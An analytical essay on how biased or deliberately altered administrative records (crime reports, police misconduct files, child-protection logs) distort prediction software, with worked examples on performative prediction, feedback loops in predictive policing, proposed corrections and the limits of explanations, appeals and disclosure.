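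The model gave each district about the right number of hot spots when it was trained on every crime. When it was trained only on reported crimes, it gave the district of Usaquén just 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had, and gave Kennedy 126.1%. The difference arose because victims in Usaquén were less likely to report crimes. In the survey, 18% of Usaquén's residents had been victims, the highest share in the city, but only 13% of those victims reported the crime, the lowest share, which is about 2.3 reports per 100 residents. In Kennedy, a smaller share of residents had been victims, 13%, but 28% of them reported the crime, or about 3.6 reports per 100 residents.

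A cell in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed on average 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model labeled it a hot spot. A much simpler model based on moving averages gave similar results, so the disparity came mainly from the data.

Akpinar and colleagues then divided each cell's predicted crime by its district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the truth, but the model still often picked the wrong cells. If a cell in Usaquén has eight crimes and victims have a 13% chance of reporting each one, there is about a one in three chance that they report none. Correcting for the district's average can't show which cells lost the most reports.

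The simulation assumed that police recorded every crime they heard about, so records were missing only because victims didn't report crimes. The survey would also have counted a crime as reported even if an officer later downgraded it. If officers downgraded crimes more in some districts than others, the errors could therefore be larger, or smaller if they downgraded most where victims reported most. Officials can also change how they record crimes when a chief starts using a new model, whereas the simulated reporting rates stayed fixed.

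A study of real data from New York supports the simulation's main finding. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combined 9.6 million residents' complaints about problems such as rats and damaged streets with about a million city inspections. They excluded inspections that seemed to follow a complaint, since those would have had the same gaps as the complaints. When a model was trained on both sources, its predictions had a correlation with the inspectors' ratings 5.3 times as high as when it was trained on complaints alone. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the complaints-only figure must have been below 0.19. Neighbourhoods with higher incomes and more white residents complained more about equally bad conditions.

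Some labels miss people even when everyone behaves honestly. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that predicts who will become homeless in Allegheny County. Its label is based on visits to shelters and other services, so it misses people who sleep in their cars or on friends' sofas. The researchers counted visits over 12 months so that the period always included a winter, when most homeless people in the county use a shelter at some point. In a warmer city, the same label could miss many more people.

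*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), which proposes ways to document biased data under the European Union's AI Act, treats some label error as inevitable, and as especially harmful when it affects a disadvantaged group. It also notes that existing methods for correcting labels depend on simplifying assumptions. For example, a developer who assumes that all districts downgrade equally would not correct the ranking of A and B.

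### Predictive policing and "dirty data"

*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) is the best-known study of corrupt police records and prediction software, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It found 13 American police forces that had used or developed predictive software during a period for which investigators or courts found corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of these, records from the period of misconduct were available to the software, and the evidence on the other four was inconclusive.

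Their strongest case is Chicago, which used a list that scored people by their risk of being involved in a shooting. By 2017 the list covered nearly 400,000 people. Several of its variables came from arrests, and federal investigators had found that the city's unconstitutional policing fell most heavily on Black and Latino residents. New Orleans had secretly used Palantir's software since 2012. Officials' presentations showed that the software drew on police reports and records of street encounters, and federal investigators had found unlawful stops and arrests there in the preceding years.

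The link between tainted police records and predictive software is weakest in Maricopa County, Arizona, where a court found that the sheriff's office had illegally stopped Latino drivers. Richardson and colleagues found no sign that the sheriff used predictive software, but the police in nearby Mesa used it and shared a data platform with the sheriff. Nobody could establish whether the sheriff's records had reached Mesa's software.

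The study shows that bad records and prediction software existed in the same place at the same time. It doesn't measure how many predictions were wrong, and Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy made it hard to "draw a straight line" from the records to the software. In their three main cases, police mostly recorded too much about people they had targeted, rather than leaving crimes out.

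Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. Nobody discovered this until 2015, after the department had begun working with PredPol, but there was no evidence that the software had used those records. PredPol left out drug crimes and traffic citations to avoid officers' bias and relied on crimes that victims reported. That protects against officers who make too many drug arrests in one neighbourhood, but officers can still record a victim's report of a serious assault as a minor offence.

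### Predicting police misconduct from police files

Some software predicts which police officers will commit misconduct, so that supervisors can offer them training or support. Much of its data comes from the officers' own department. Bryan Stroube, whose work appears in Invisible Institute's *Academic work citing CPDP*, points out that organisations usually decide which of their own members' actions to record as misconduct. Supervisors may leave misconduct unrecorded to protect friends or to avoid a scandal that would damage their own careers.

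*Predicting Police Misconduct* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024) tested how much this matters in Chicago. The researchers had about 114,000 records, one for each officer in each year from 2010 to 2018. Their models used past complaints, reports of force, arrests, attendance and assignments to predict misconduct over the next two years. For misconduct on duty, the label was a complaint that investigators had upheld. Investigators upheld only 3.1% of such complaints, so the label depended heavily on which ones they chose to uphold.

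Investigators may tend to clear officers with powerful friends. If those officers work in certain units, a model could learn that the units are safe. It would then be what Stoddard and colleagues call a "clout predictor". They express the problem as Y = Y* + Δ, where Y is recorded misconduct, Y* is true misconduct and Δ is the error. If Δ is unrelated to the facts the model uses, it only makes the predictions less precise. If the model can predict Δ, it will learn who gets away with misconduct as well as who commits it.

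The share of complaints against Chicago police officers that investigators upheld rose sharply from 2017, after the city introduced body cameras and overhauled the agency that investigates complaints. Misconduct itself probably hadn't increased, because total complaints, police shootings and reports of force all fell. The researchers therefore trained one model on the earlier, less reliable labels and another on the later ones, then compared which officers each model flagged as high-risk in 2017.

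| Which model flagged the officers | Share with later misconduct on duty |
|---|---|
| Both | 27% |
| Only the model trained on later records | 22.1% |
| Only the model trained on earlier records | 6% |
| All officers, for comparison | 2.9% |

The earlier records caused the model to miss a group of officers who were more than seven times as likely as average to commit misconduct. But even the officers whom only the earlier model flagged had twice the average rate. The two models did not differ in this way for off-duty misconduct, so the difference probably didn't come only from using older data. Stoddard and colleagues conclude that errors in the records are "a concern but not a fatal one".

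That conclusion is reasonable for Chicago, but the test can detect only the errors that the reforms fixed. If some officers' connections protected them both before and after 2017, both models would rate them as safe, and they would also appear safe in the later records used to check the predictions.

Lawsuits are a more independent check. *Good Cop, Bad Cop* (2019), by Rozema and Schanzenbach, found that civilians' allegations against Chicago officers strongly predicted later civil rights litigation, especially for the officers with the worst records. A police department can't prevent a lawsuit by rejecting a complaint, although many victims never sue.

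Stoddard and colleagues also found that complaints investigators had not upheld helped predict complaints they later upheld. A simple count of past complaints worked fairly well. Complaints that weren't upheld are useful partly because they come from outside the department. Yet many American departments destroy or restrict access to them, often arguing that unproven accusations shouldn't harm an officer's career. That is a fair concern about discipline, but destroying the files removes some of the features hardest for departments to manipulate.

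### When a biased record still beats human judgement

Officials make mistakes even without software. They get tired, remember dramatic cases and disagree with one another. Rambachan and Roth cite research showing that a model trained on selected cases can improve on human decisions if those decisions are inconsistent enough. A biased record can therefore still be worth using, depending on the size and pattern of the bias.

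Suppose a chief who relies on experience picks the more dangerous of two districts 60% of the time. If district A records 90% of its incidents instead of 70%, the records show about 90 incidents in A and 80 in B. A model would then rank the districts correctly about 77% of the time with one month of data and over 99% of the time with a year's, which is better than the chief. If A records 70%, the model is right only 20% of the time after a month and almost never after a year, so the chief does much better.

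A biased record is also more useful for telling extremes apart than for making close decisions. If police record 60% of the robberies on a street that had 40, the data still show 24, far more than on a street that had five, all of them recorded. This may help explain why the Chicago officers whom both models flagged had such a high rate of misconduct. Moderate omissions are a smaller problem for an agency that uses a model only to find its few worst cases than for one that ranks hundreds of similar streets.

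Biased records can also show trends if the bias stays the same. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to criticism of the large vaccination surveys, argues that a survey may be suitable for tracking changes even if its estimate of the overall level is wrong. If a district always records 70% of its thefts, a 10% rise in thefts will appear as a 10% rise in the records. But officials who manipulate figures often do so to change the trend, and in Washington the pressure on commanders appears to have increased while recorded crime was falling.

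The comparison also depends on what the official knows. A chief at headquarters who reads the same monthly totals as the model will probably make the same mistake, so using the model may do little harm. A district commander who has told officers to record burglaries as lost property knows roughly where the missing burglaries happened. If that commander stops deciding where to send patrols and follows the model instead, officers may stop visiting streets the commander knew were dangerous.

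## When recommendations change what officials record

The example of the two districts assumed that officers in district A would keep recording 70% of incidents whatever the software predicted. In practice, a prediction can change what officials record. If a high prediction brings inspectors to a police station, its commander has a new reason to record fewer assaults. If it brings extra patrols, officers will come across more assaults and record more. Either way, the model's predictions affect the records used to train its next version.

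### The performative prediction framework

Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source, which the model doesn't affect. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, replaced the fixed source with one that depends on the model in use. Their framework needs five symbols:

- θ (theta) stands for the model's settings, meaning all the numbers that training adjusts.
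- z is one row of data, with its features and its label.
- D(θ) is the distribution of rows that appears once an institution uses the model with settings θ.
- ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on row z. A common choice is the squared difference between the prediction and the label.
- PR(θ) is the performative risk, the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces.

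In symbols, PR(θ) is the average of ℓ(z; θ) over rows z drawn from D(θ). Because θ appears in both the loss and the distribution, changing the model changes both its predictions and the data that the developer will check them against. The developer rarely knows in advance what data an untried model would produce, so they usually retrain. They collect the data that appeared under the current model, find the settings with the lowest average loss on those data, deploy the new model and repeat.

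A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data its own use would produce. A developer can check for stability with the data at hand, but checking for optimality requires knowing how people would react to every other model. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them.

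### An official who omits half a case

Suppose a police station's area has 100 assaults every month. A high prediction brings scrutiny, so the commander leaves out half an assault for each one predicted:

record = 100 − ½ × prediction

The commander recorded every assault before the software arrived, so the first model predicts 100 assaults. The commander then omits 50 and records 50. After retraining, the model predicts 50, so the scrutiny eases and the commander omits only 25.

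| Month | Prediction | Assaults omitted | Assaults recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 3 | 75 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 31.25 | 68.75 |
| Eventually | 66.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

The predictions alternate between too high and too low before settling at 66.7, where the prediction equals the record (p = 100 − p/2). Each retraining halves the distance from that point, and after six retrainings the prediction is within one assault of it.

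Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for this kind of convergence, which uses three more quantities. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. (They measure the movement by the "earth mover's distance", the least average distance that someone would have to shift the rows to turn one distribution into the other.) The smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the settings change. The strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards on either side of its lowest point. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

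ε < γ/β.

Each retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. A sharply curved loss keeps the best-fitting model from moving far when the data shift a little. In the commander's case, the model has one setting, its prediction. Raising it by ten lowers the record by five, so ε is ½. The slope of the squared loss is 2 × (prediction − record), so β and γ are both 2 and γ/β is 1. Since ½ is less than 1, retraining converges, and the distance halves each time, as in the table.

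If the commander omitted one assault for each one predicted, ε would be 1 and the condition would fail. The predictions would alternate between 100 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example with a threshold, in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise, and no stable point exists. They also proved that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three requirements is missing, so a loss that is smooth and convex but not strongly convex isn't enough.

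Government agencies often use thresholds, for example by inspecting everyone above a certain score and nobody below it. Even without thresholds, officials may take time to learn what a new model does. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the standard framework assumes the data have finished adjusting before the developer retrains. Drivers might adapt to a navigation app within hours, but loan applicants might take years to adapt to a bank's model. A variant called stateful performative prediction lets the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model, so it can describe a commander whose habits change slowly.

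### A perfect fit to the wrong figure

Once the predictions settle at 66.7, they match the records exactly, so the model would make no errors on held-out records and retraining would not change it. But the area still has 100 assaults a month, and a third of them are missing from the records.

Searching for the performatively optimal model doesn't help. With a prediction of p, the squared loss on the resulting record is

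(100 − ½p − p)² = (100 − 1.5p)².

This reaches zero at p = 66.7, and a squared loss can't go below zero, so the stable point is also the performative optimum.

| Prediction | Record it produces | Error against the record | Error against the true figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 75 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 66.7 | 66.7 | 0 | 33.3 |
| 50 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Only a prediction of 100 matches what happens on the street, but it is off by 50 when the developer checks it against the record. The record is complete only when the prediction is 0, the worst one, because the commander then has nothing to fear.

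Stable and optimal models can also differ. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias grows with the forecast. Suppose it would land heads 70% of the time without any forecast, and each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds a tenth of a point. The stable forecast is about 72.2%, which is also how often the coin then lands heads. The optimal forecast is 75%, even though the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A model can therefore reduce its loss by fitting current data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by making the data more predictable, which they call steering.

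Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models lie close together if the data react weakly to the model and the loss is well behaved. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that in other cases a stable model can have a far higher performative risk than the best one, and they developed ways to minimise that risk directly. But minimising it could make matters worse where officials control the records. For example, a tax office might find fraud only by inspecting the firms that its software flags. If the model predicts no fraud anywhere, the office inspects no firms and records no fraud, so the model's performative risk is zero. The model is then both stable and optimal, even though it never catches anyone.

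The same numbers could also come from an honest commander whose patrols prevent assaults. Suppose each predicted assault brings enough patrols to prevent half an assault. The records would again go 50, 75, 62.5 and settle at 66.7, but the area would really have 66.7 assaults a month, and the model's prediction would be correct. Perdomo and colleagues mention deterrence by patrols as one way predictions can change outcomes. Someone with only the predictions and the police records couldn't tell whether a city had prevented a third of its assaults or left them out of the records.

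### Can a forecast that changes the outcome be accurate?

Economists argued about this long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern held that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people would react to any authoritative forecast and change the outcome. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the proof with a square that has predictions along the bottom and outcomes up the side. An unbroken line from the left edge to the right must touch the diagonal, where the prediction equals the outcome. The commander's line crosses the diagonal at 66.7, so a prediction of 66.7 would come true.

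This argument shows that an accurate forecast exists but not how to find one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an efficient method and drops the continuity requirement. The paper's standard of accuracy is multicalibration, which requires predictions to match outcomes on average, both overall and within many groups chosen in advance. For example, if a model gives some cases a 30% chance, the event should happen in about 30% of them, in rich areas and in poor ones.

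The method starts with an algorithm that makes one prediction at a time and corrects itself after each outcome. Such algorithms keep their average errors small even against an opponent who sees each prediction before choosing the outcome. Perdomo then builds a single predictor that picks at random among the algorithm's successive versions. With n observations, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, about as fast as in ordinary learning.

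The proof allows officials to react to predictions in almost any way, but it requires that outcomes lie within a fixed range, that predictions not change the features, and that each outcome depend only on that case's features and its own prediction. Crime prediction software can easily violate the last two assumptions, because last month's records are often among this month's features, and a patrol car sent to one district has to leave another. Kehrenberg and colleagues make a similar point about schools that use predictions to decide which pupils to help, where money spent on one pupil isn't available for the next.

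The theorem also concerns the outcome the learner observes, which for a police force is the record. Suppose an incident happens at a station every month. The commander records it if the software's score is below 0.5 but omits it if the score is 0.5 or higher, because a score that high triggers an inspection. No fixed score can match the records. But if the software chose at random each month between 0.499 and 0.5, the commander would record about half the incidents, and the average score would match the average record. The software would be accurate by Perdomo's standard, whose tests treat nearly identical scores alike, even though the true rate is 100%. An auditor who sorted the months by exact score would see that incidents disappear from the record once the score reaches 0.5.

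Perdomo himself argues that accuracy of this kind is often undesirable. In his example, an event's true chance is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a hair above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but the average squared error is about 0.25, which is nearly the worst possible. Forecasting either 0% or 100% would reduce the error to 0.01, because the outcome would match the forecast 99% of the time. Perdomo concludes that good prediction in social settings has to consider which outcomes the forecasts bring about. If the event is a crime, the city has an obvious reason to prefer a forecast that makes it less likely, but it gains nothing if the forecast only reduces the number of crimes recorded.

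### When attention creates records

The commander's reaction is self-negating because a high prediction lowers the recorded figure, but other reactions are self-fulfilling. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a survey of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give hospital examples of both. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents the return. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient may die as a result.

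*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the self-fulfilling loop in policing with an urn of red and black balls. One officer covers two areas. Each day the officer draws a ball and puts it back, then patrols area A if the ball was red and area B if it was black. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. The mix of balls represents the software's current estimate of how crime divides between the areas.

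If both areas have the same crime rate, the mix eventually settles at a split that depends on luck and on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so the software never learns that the areas are equal. If the rates differ at all, the area with the higher rate ends up with every patrol. With a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance in B, B should get about 52% of the patrols, but in the long run it gets 100%.

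Residents' reports reduce the problem, because people can phone the police from an area that no officer has visited. Let w be the weight on officers' discoveries and 1 − w the weight on residents' reports, and let a and b be the crime rates in the two areas. Assuming that both sources reflect the true rates, and that b is the larger, A's long-run share of patrols, x, is the smaller solution of

w(b − a)x² − [w(b − a) + (1 − w)(a + b)]x + (1 − w)a = 0.

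For rates of 10% and 11%, the equation gives these results:

| Weight on officers' discoveries | B's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 52.4% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 90% | 62.4% |
| 99% | 91.0% |
| 100% | 100% |

Ensign and colleagues rightly emphasise that reports never remove the distortion entirely, though with equal weights the remaining distortion is about one percentage point in this example. The loop is most dangerous for offences that police mainly discover themselves, such as drug possession, and much less dangerous for burglary.

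Their correction discards some of the discoveries. If software sends officers to A 90% of the time and to B 10% of the time, it should ignore 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. Suppose officers make 90 visits to A and 10 to B, and find a crime on one visit in ten in each area. They discover nine crimes in A and one in B. After the discards, an average of 0.9 remain from each area, which correctly reflects their equal crime rates. The rule works because an area's discoveries are proportional to its crime rate multiplied by its share of patrols. Keeping a fraction of them equal to the other area's share means that both crime rates are multiplied by the same number, the product of the two shares. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people who were more likely to be in the sample. The correction doesn't discard any crimes reported by residents.

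Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on Oakland, California, using police records and estimates of drug use from public health data. By those estimates, the area with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of the patrols split between it and the area with the second most. In the urn simulation with discoveries only, its share approached 100%, but with the correction it stayed close to the right figure. They also simulated a year of PredPol's model 300 times. With the correction, its patrol shares were still noisy but moved around the right ratio instead of swinging wildly.

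The correction depends on officers recording crimes at the true rate. Suppose the true rate is 11% in A and 10% in B, but officers in A record only 80% of the crimes they find, while officers in B record them all. The recorded rate in A is then 8.8%, against 10% in B. Without the correction, every patrol eventually goes to B. With it, B gets 53% of the patrols when it should get 48%, so the error is smaller but still favours the wrong area. Ensign and colleagues warn that their remedies might stop working if records don't track crime.

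The two kinds of loop can also cancel each other out in the records. If extra patrols discover half an assault for each one predicted, and a nervous commander omits half an assault for each one predicted, the recorded total won't change with the prediction. A developer could easily conclude that the software had no effect on the data.

### How strong are these loops in practice?

Most of the evidence comes from simulations. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* compared predictive software in Baltimore with ordinary hot-spot policing, which uses simpler statistics. Both developed feedback loops. Over 300 simulated days the predictive software was more accurate and less biased on average, but its bias grew faster, so it could do worse over a longer period. In some versions the loop sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods, the reverse of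 what earlier research on Oakland had found. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the city and its records, so a city has good reason to run such a simulation before buying the software.

The Baltimore study also reviews earlier experiments. Chapman and colleagues scattered artificial crimes over a map, then simulated PredPol sending police to the ten top-ranked areas. Clear hot spots appeared within 48 days, even though the crimes were placed at random. None appeared when the researchers removed the feedback. The Baltimore researchers suggest that the shortage of police may be part of the cause, since only ten areas could receive patrols even if the others were similar.

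Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist who helped develop PredPol's method, tested what happens when officers downgrade crimes. He removed between 2% and 20% of the crimes from a real dataset and refitted the model. Only substantial downgrading noticeably changed the model's parameters, while adding false crimes had a noticeable effect at 10%. This is mildly reassuring about occasional downgrading, but Brantingham changed the records once, by a fixed percentage, so his test can't show what happens when officers react to each new prediction.

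Brantingham and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in Los Angeles, in which human analysts chose the hot spots on some days and software on others. They found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between the two kinds of day. The trial is better evidence of what officers do on a given day than a simulation is. It didn't measure where patrols would end up after years of retraining the software, which is when a runaway loop would appear.

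Feedback can also distort comparisons between models. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated people choosing items such as films from recommended lists. Retraining the recommenders on those choices made the simulated people's behaviour more alike without making them better off. Chaney and colleagues also point out that held-out tests on such data favour recommenders similar to the one that shaped the data. If a police force compares its current software with a rival product using records from streets the current software chose, the comparison favours the current software.

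Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has collected a distribution map, D(θ), by deploying a series of models and recording the data that followed. They note that this could be expensive or even unethical. The commander's half an assault is therefore an illustration, and nobody knows how strongly real officials react to a prediction.

### Separating the record from the event

The standard framework treats data collected after a model is put to use as the truth the model should match. That is reasonable for a navigation app, because traffic on a recommended road actually gets worse. It fails when officials leave information out of their records, because the prediction changes the record of an event but may not change the event itself.

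Recent surveys discuss closely related problems, but not this one. Kehrenberg and colleagues ask whether using a model changes the true label or only the features, and note that new labels can be slow and expensive to obtain. Fybish and Susnjak list six kinds of feedback loop, one of which covers people who respond strategically to a model. Their example is a patient who exaggerates symptoms to get more follow-up care, so the person gaming the system is the subject of the record, not the official who keeps it.

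The framework needs both the true outcome, Y, and the recorded outcome, S, to describe the commander. D(θ) then has to be a joint distribution over the features, Y and S, and the reporting rate that connects Y to S can change with the model. The usual performative risk measures the gap between the prediction and S, but an agency that wants to prevent assaults needs the gap between the prediction and Y. In the commander's example, the gap between the prediction and Y is zero when the model predicts 100 and one third of the true total at the stable point. Including both outcomes also distinguishes deterrence, which lowers Y and S, from omission, which lowers only S.

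*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) offers a way to recover part of what is missing. It assumes that the average outcome is a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the model, plus a fixed multiple of the prediction. The commander's records fit this assumption, with a signal of 100 and a multiple of −½. Two retrainings are enough to work out both numbers. The predictions went from 100 to 50 to 75, so they changed by −50 and then +25. Dividing the second change by the first gives the multiple, −½. Adding half of the first prediction to the second gives the signal, 50 + 50 = 100, which is the true figure.

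The method recovers the true number of assaults only if the commander kept complete records before the software arrived. If the commander had always left out 20 of the 100 assaults, the method would recover a stable signal of 80. It also assumes that nothing else changes between retrainings. If true assaults rose from 100 to 110 before the second retraining, the predictions would go 100, 50, 85, and the same calculation would give 120. Because deterrence produces the same numbers as omission, the method shows what the records would contain without the model's influence but not why they changed.

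Hardt's formulas also show that districts keep their order if their officials react equally strongly, because they then all end up with the same reporting rate. But suppose district A has 100 assaults and omits half an assault for each one predicted, while district B has 80 and omits a tenth. The predictions settle at 66.7 for A and 72.7 for B, so the safer district ranks as the more dangerous one. Hardt proposes a penalty on large predictions to keep retraining from swinging back and forth, but a penalty doesn't restore missing cases. If the commander omits one assault for each one predicted, a penalty half as large as the squared prediction would stop the predictions from alternating endlessly between 100 and 0. They would settle at 40, which is further from the truth than 50, the stable point without the penalty.

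Another approach is to compare periods with and without the model. *Performative Prediction* has no term for a model that isn't in use, as *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) observes, so its framework can't express the effect of introducing one. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) recommends predicting what would happen without the intervention, which under certain conditions avoids the need to retrain. Both ideas would help in the commander's case if he or she recorded assaults honestly while the model wasn't in use. But a commander who knew those records would set next year's predictions would have a reason to omit assaults then too.

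In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the sample of people a model learns from and the wider population. One of their examples is a job centre in Bavaria that tests software for predicting long-term unemployment before the rest of Germany adopts it. In the worst case, people in the sample react in ways that confirm the predictions, while people in the wider population react in ways that contradict them. They also find that the more an agency's predictions change people's lives, the less reliably it can learn about them, and they illustrate this trade-off with German employment records from 1975 to 2017. The commander's records differ from what happens on the streets in much the same way, except that the records contain false outcomes for everyone's use, not real outcomes for some people.

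The closest formal work so far is *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), which studies outcomes that stay hidden because of the model's own decisions. For example, a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes a version of this problem that doctors have long known as verification bias, in which a test result determines whether a patient gets the biopsy that would show if the test was right. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that retraining only on the visible outcomes can move a model's settings as far from the correct ones as the allowed range permits, even if nobody reacts to the predictions.

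Their remedy is to set a lower and an upper limit on each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, then train the model against a near-worst case within those limits. This model stays within a known distance of the one they would get with full information, and the distance shrinks as the limits get tighter or the bank accepts more applicants. In a lending simulation, it performed almost as well as a model trained on every outcome.

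The remedy would be harder for a police force to use than for a bank. A bank knows which applicants it rejected, so it knows which outcomes are missing. In police data, an omitted assault looks the same as no assault, because both appear as a zero. The force would therefore have to treat every zero as doubtful and get its limits from someone the commander doesn't control.

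## Who answers for a recommendation built on altered records

People who suspect a recommendation is wrong can ask for an explanation, appeal or press for an audit. All three rely on the records, so they work badly when the error comes from something an official left out.

### Explanations, appeals and audits

Suppose a child-protection office uses a score that starts at 10, then adds 20 points for each earlier report of harm and 5 for each recent change of address. Staff investigate any case that scores 40 or more. A boy with two earlier reports and one move should score 55. But a manager logged both reports as requests for advice because the office was behind on investigations at the time, so the software gives him 15. If his grandmother asks why nobody came, the office can answer that he had moved once and had no earlier reports on file, which accurately describes how the software reached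 its score.

The grandmother may remember making the reports, but she could not find the fault if the missing records concerned other children. If 40 of 100 similar families went on to harm a child and the office recorded only 10 of those cases, the model would learn a risk of 10%, and even a full printout of its weights would not reveal the other 30 cases.

The European Commission's *Article 86* text gives people in the European Union a right to an explanation when a high-risk AI system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer group BEUC, argues that it should also cover the system's purpose, the types of personal data and the specific data used. But even a complete list of the data used would leave out the boy's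 two reports. The right also belongs only to someone who is subject to a decision, and a shopkeeper would struggle to show that software ranking her street fortieth for patrols made her subject to one.

Appeals tend to correct scores that overstate risk more often than scores that understate it. A father whose family gets too high a score has reason to complain, but when a score is too low, the person at risk is a child who has probably never heard of the score. Suppose an office has 100 files that overstate a family's risk and 100 that understate it. If appeals correct half of the overstatements and none of the understatements, 50 files still overstate risk and 100 understate it. A model retrained on these files will probably underestimate risk, even though every correction was justified.

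An auditor who relies on the agency's own files will miss the omission, just as a held-out test does. Checks for discrimination can fail the same way, as with the Texas trooper who relabelled failed searches.

An official who supplied the altered records can later cite the software's recommendation as neutral. Levy and colleagues describe how Stanford Medical Center's system for allocating Covid-19 vaccines put senior administrators ahead of frontline workers. Staff blamed a "very complex algorithm" that "clearly didn't work right", although it had followed the rules that decision-makers gave it. Critics could refute that excuse by reading the rules, but this wouldn't work against a police commander whose officers had downgraded burglaries, because the rules might be sensible and the problem would be in the records. If residents asked why patrols had stopped coming, the commander could point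 to the software's ranking, and the developer could point to the data that the police had supplied.

### Does disclosure help people cheat?

Outsiders would be more likely to find such faults if they knew what the software used, but agencies often refuse to tell them. In 2020 Britain's borders inspector recommended that the Home Office publish as much as possible about a tool that helped it review visitor visa applications. The Home Office refused, saying that publication would help "unscrupulous parties to actively manipulate the immigration system" and damage international relations, as Sinclair, a research fellow at the Public Law Project, recounts in the *Law Gazette*. The Home Office also withheld some of the criteria it uses to pick out possible sham marriages. After disabled people complained of repeated investigations, the benefits department refused to name any of the factors in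 a fraud-detection system.

Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that this fear is often exaggerated. In their view, disclosure seriously increases harmful gaming only if all of these conditions hold:

- The model relies on features that are only loosely tied to what the agency wants to know.
- The disclosure concerns features that people can change.
- Changing them is worth the cost.
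- The change improves the person's score without making the person any more deserving.

The visa tool shows how the answer can differ from one feature to the next. A legal challenge that led to its suspension alleged that the tool used nationality. Applicants can't change their nationality to get a better result, so disclosing that feature wouldn't have helped anyone cheat, and, as Sinclair points out, it would have let people argue about whether the Home Office should use it. But if the tool favoured applicants with savings, someone could borrow money for a month to raise their bank balance and return it after the decision, which meets all four conditions. The Home Office might therefore have good reason to keep some features secret, but that doesn't justify refusing to discuss the rest.

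An agency can also name the features without publishing their weights. Suppose a visa is worth £1,000 to an applicant, and padding a bank account costs £200. If the full formula is public and padding raises the chance of approval by 90 percentage points, padding is worth £900. If the applicant knows only that savings count, and padding raises the chance by 10 points on average, it is worth £100, which is less than it costs. Cofone and Strandburg note that banks already disclose what goes into a credit decision but keep the exact weights secret.

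This argument is weaker against professionals. An adviser who files hundreds of visa applications a year can compare the results, roughly work out the weights, and sell that knowledge to clients. Cofone and Strandburg rely partly on the difficulty of coordinating changes to many features at once, which is a bigger obstacle for a lone applicant than for a firm. Applying their conditions is still better than a blanket refusal, and an agency can check them one feature at a time.

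They are also right that agencies have their own motives for secrecy. An agency may exaggerate the risk of gaming to hide bias or a badly designed tool. Agencies can withhold information even from official reviewers. New York City set up a task force in 2018 to recommend how it should govern its automated systems, but according to Levy and colleagues, the city was reluctant to provide data on the systems it used. The task force spent months debating, among other things, whether an Excel spreadsheet counted as an automated system.

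### The people who don't need disclosure

Cofone and Strandburg write about applicants, defendants and others whom the software scores. These people seldom record the data themselves, so Cofone and Strandburg usually treat the input data and the choice of outcome as safe from gaming. Neither is safe from an official who keeps the records. A police commander can alter the model's inputs for a whole district and the labels the model will learn from next year.

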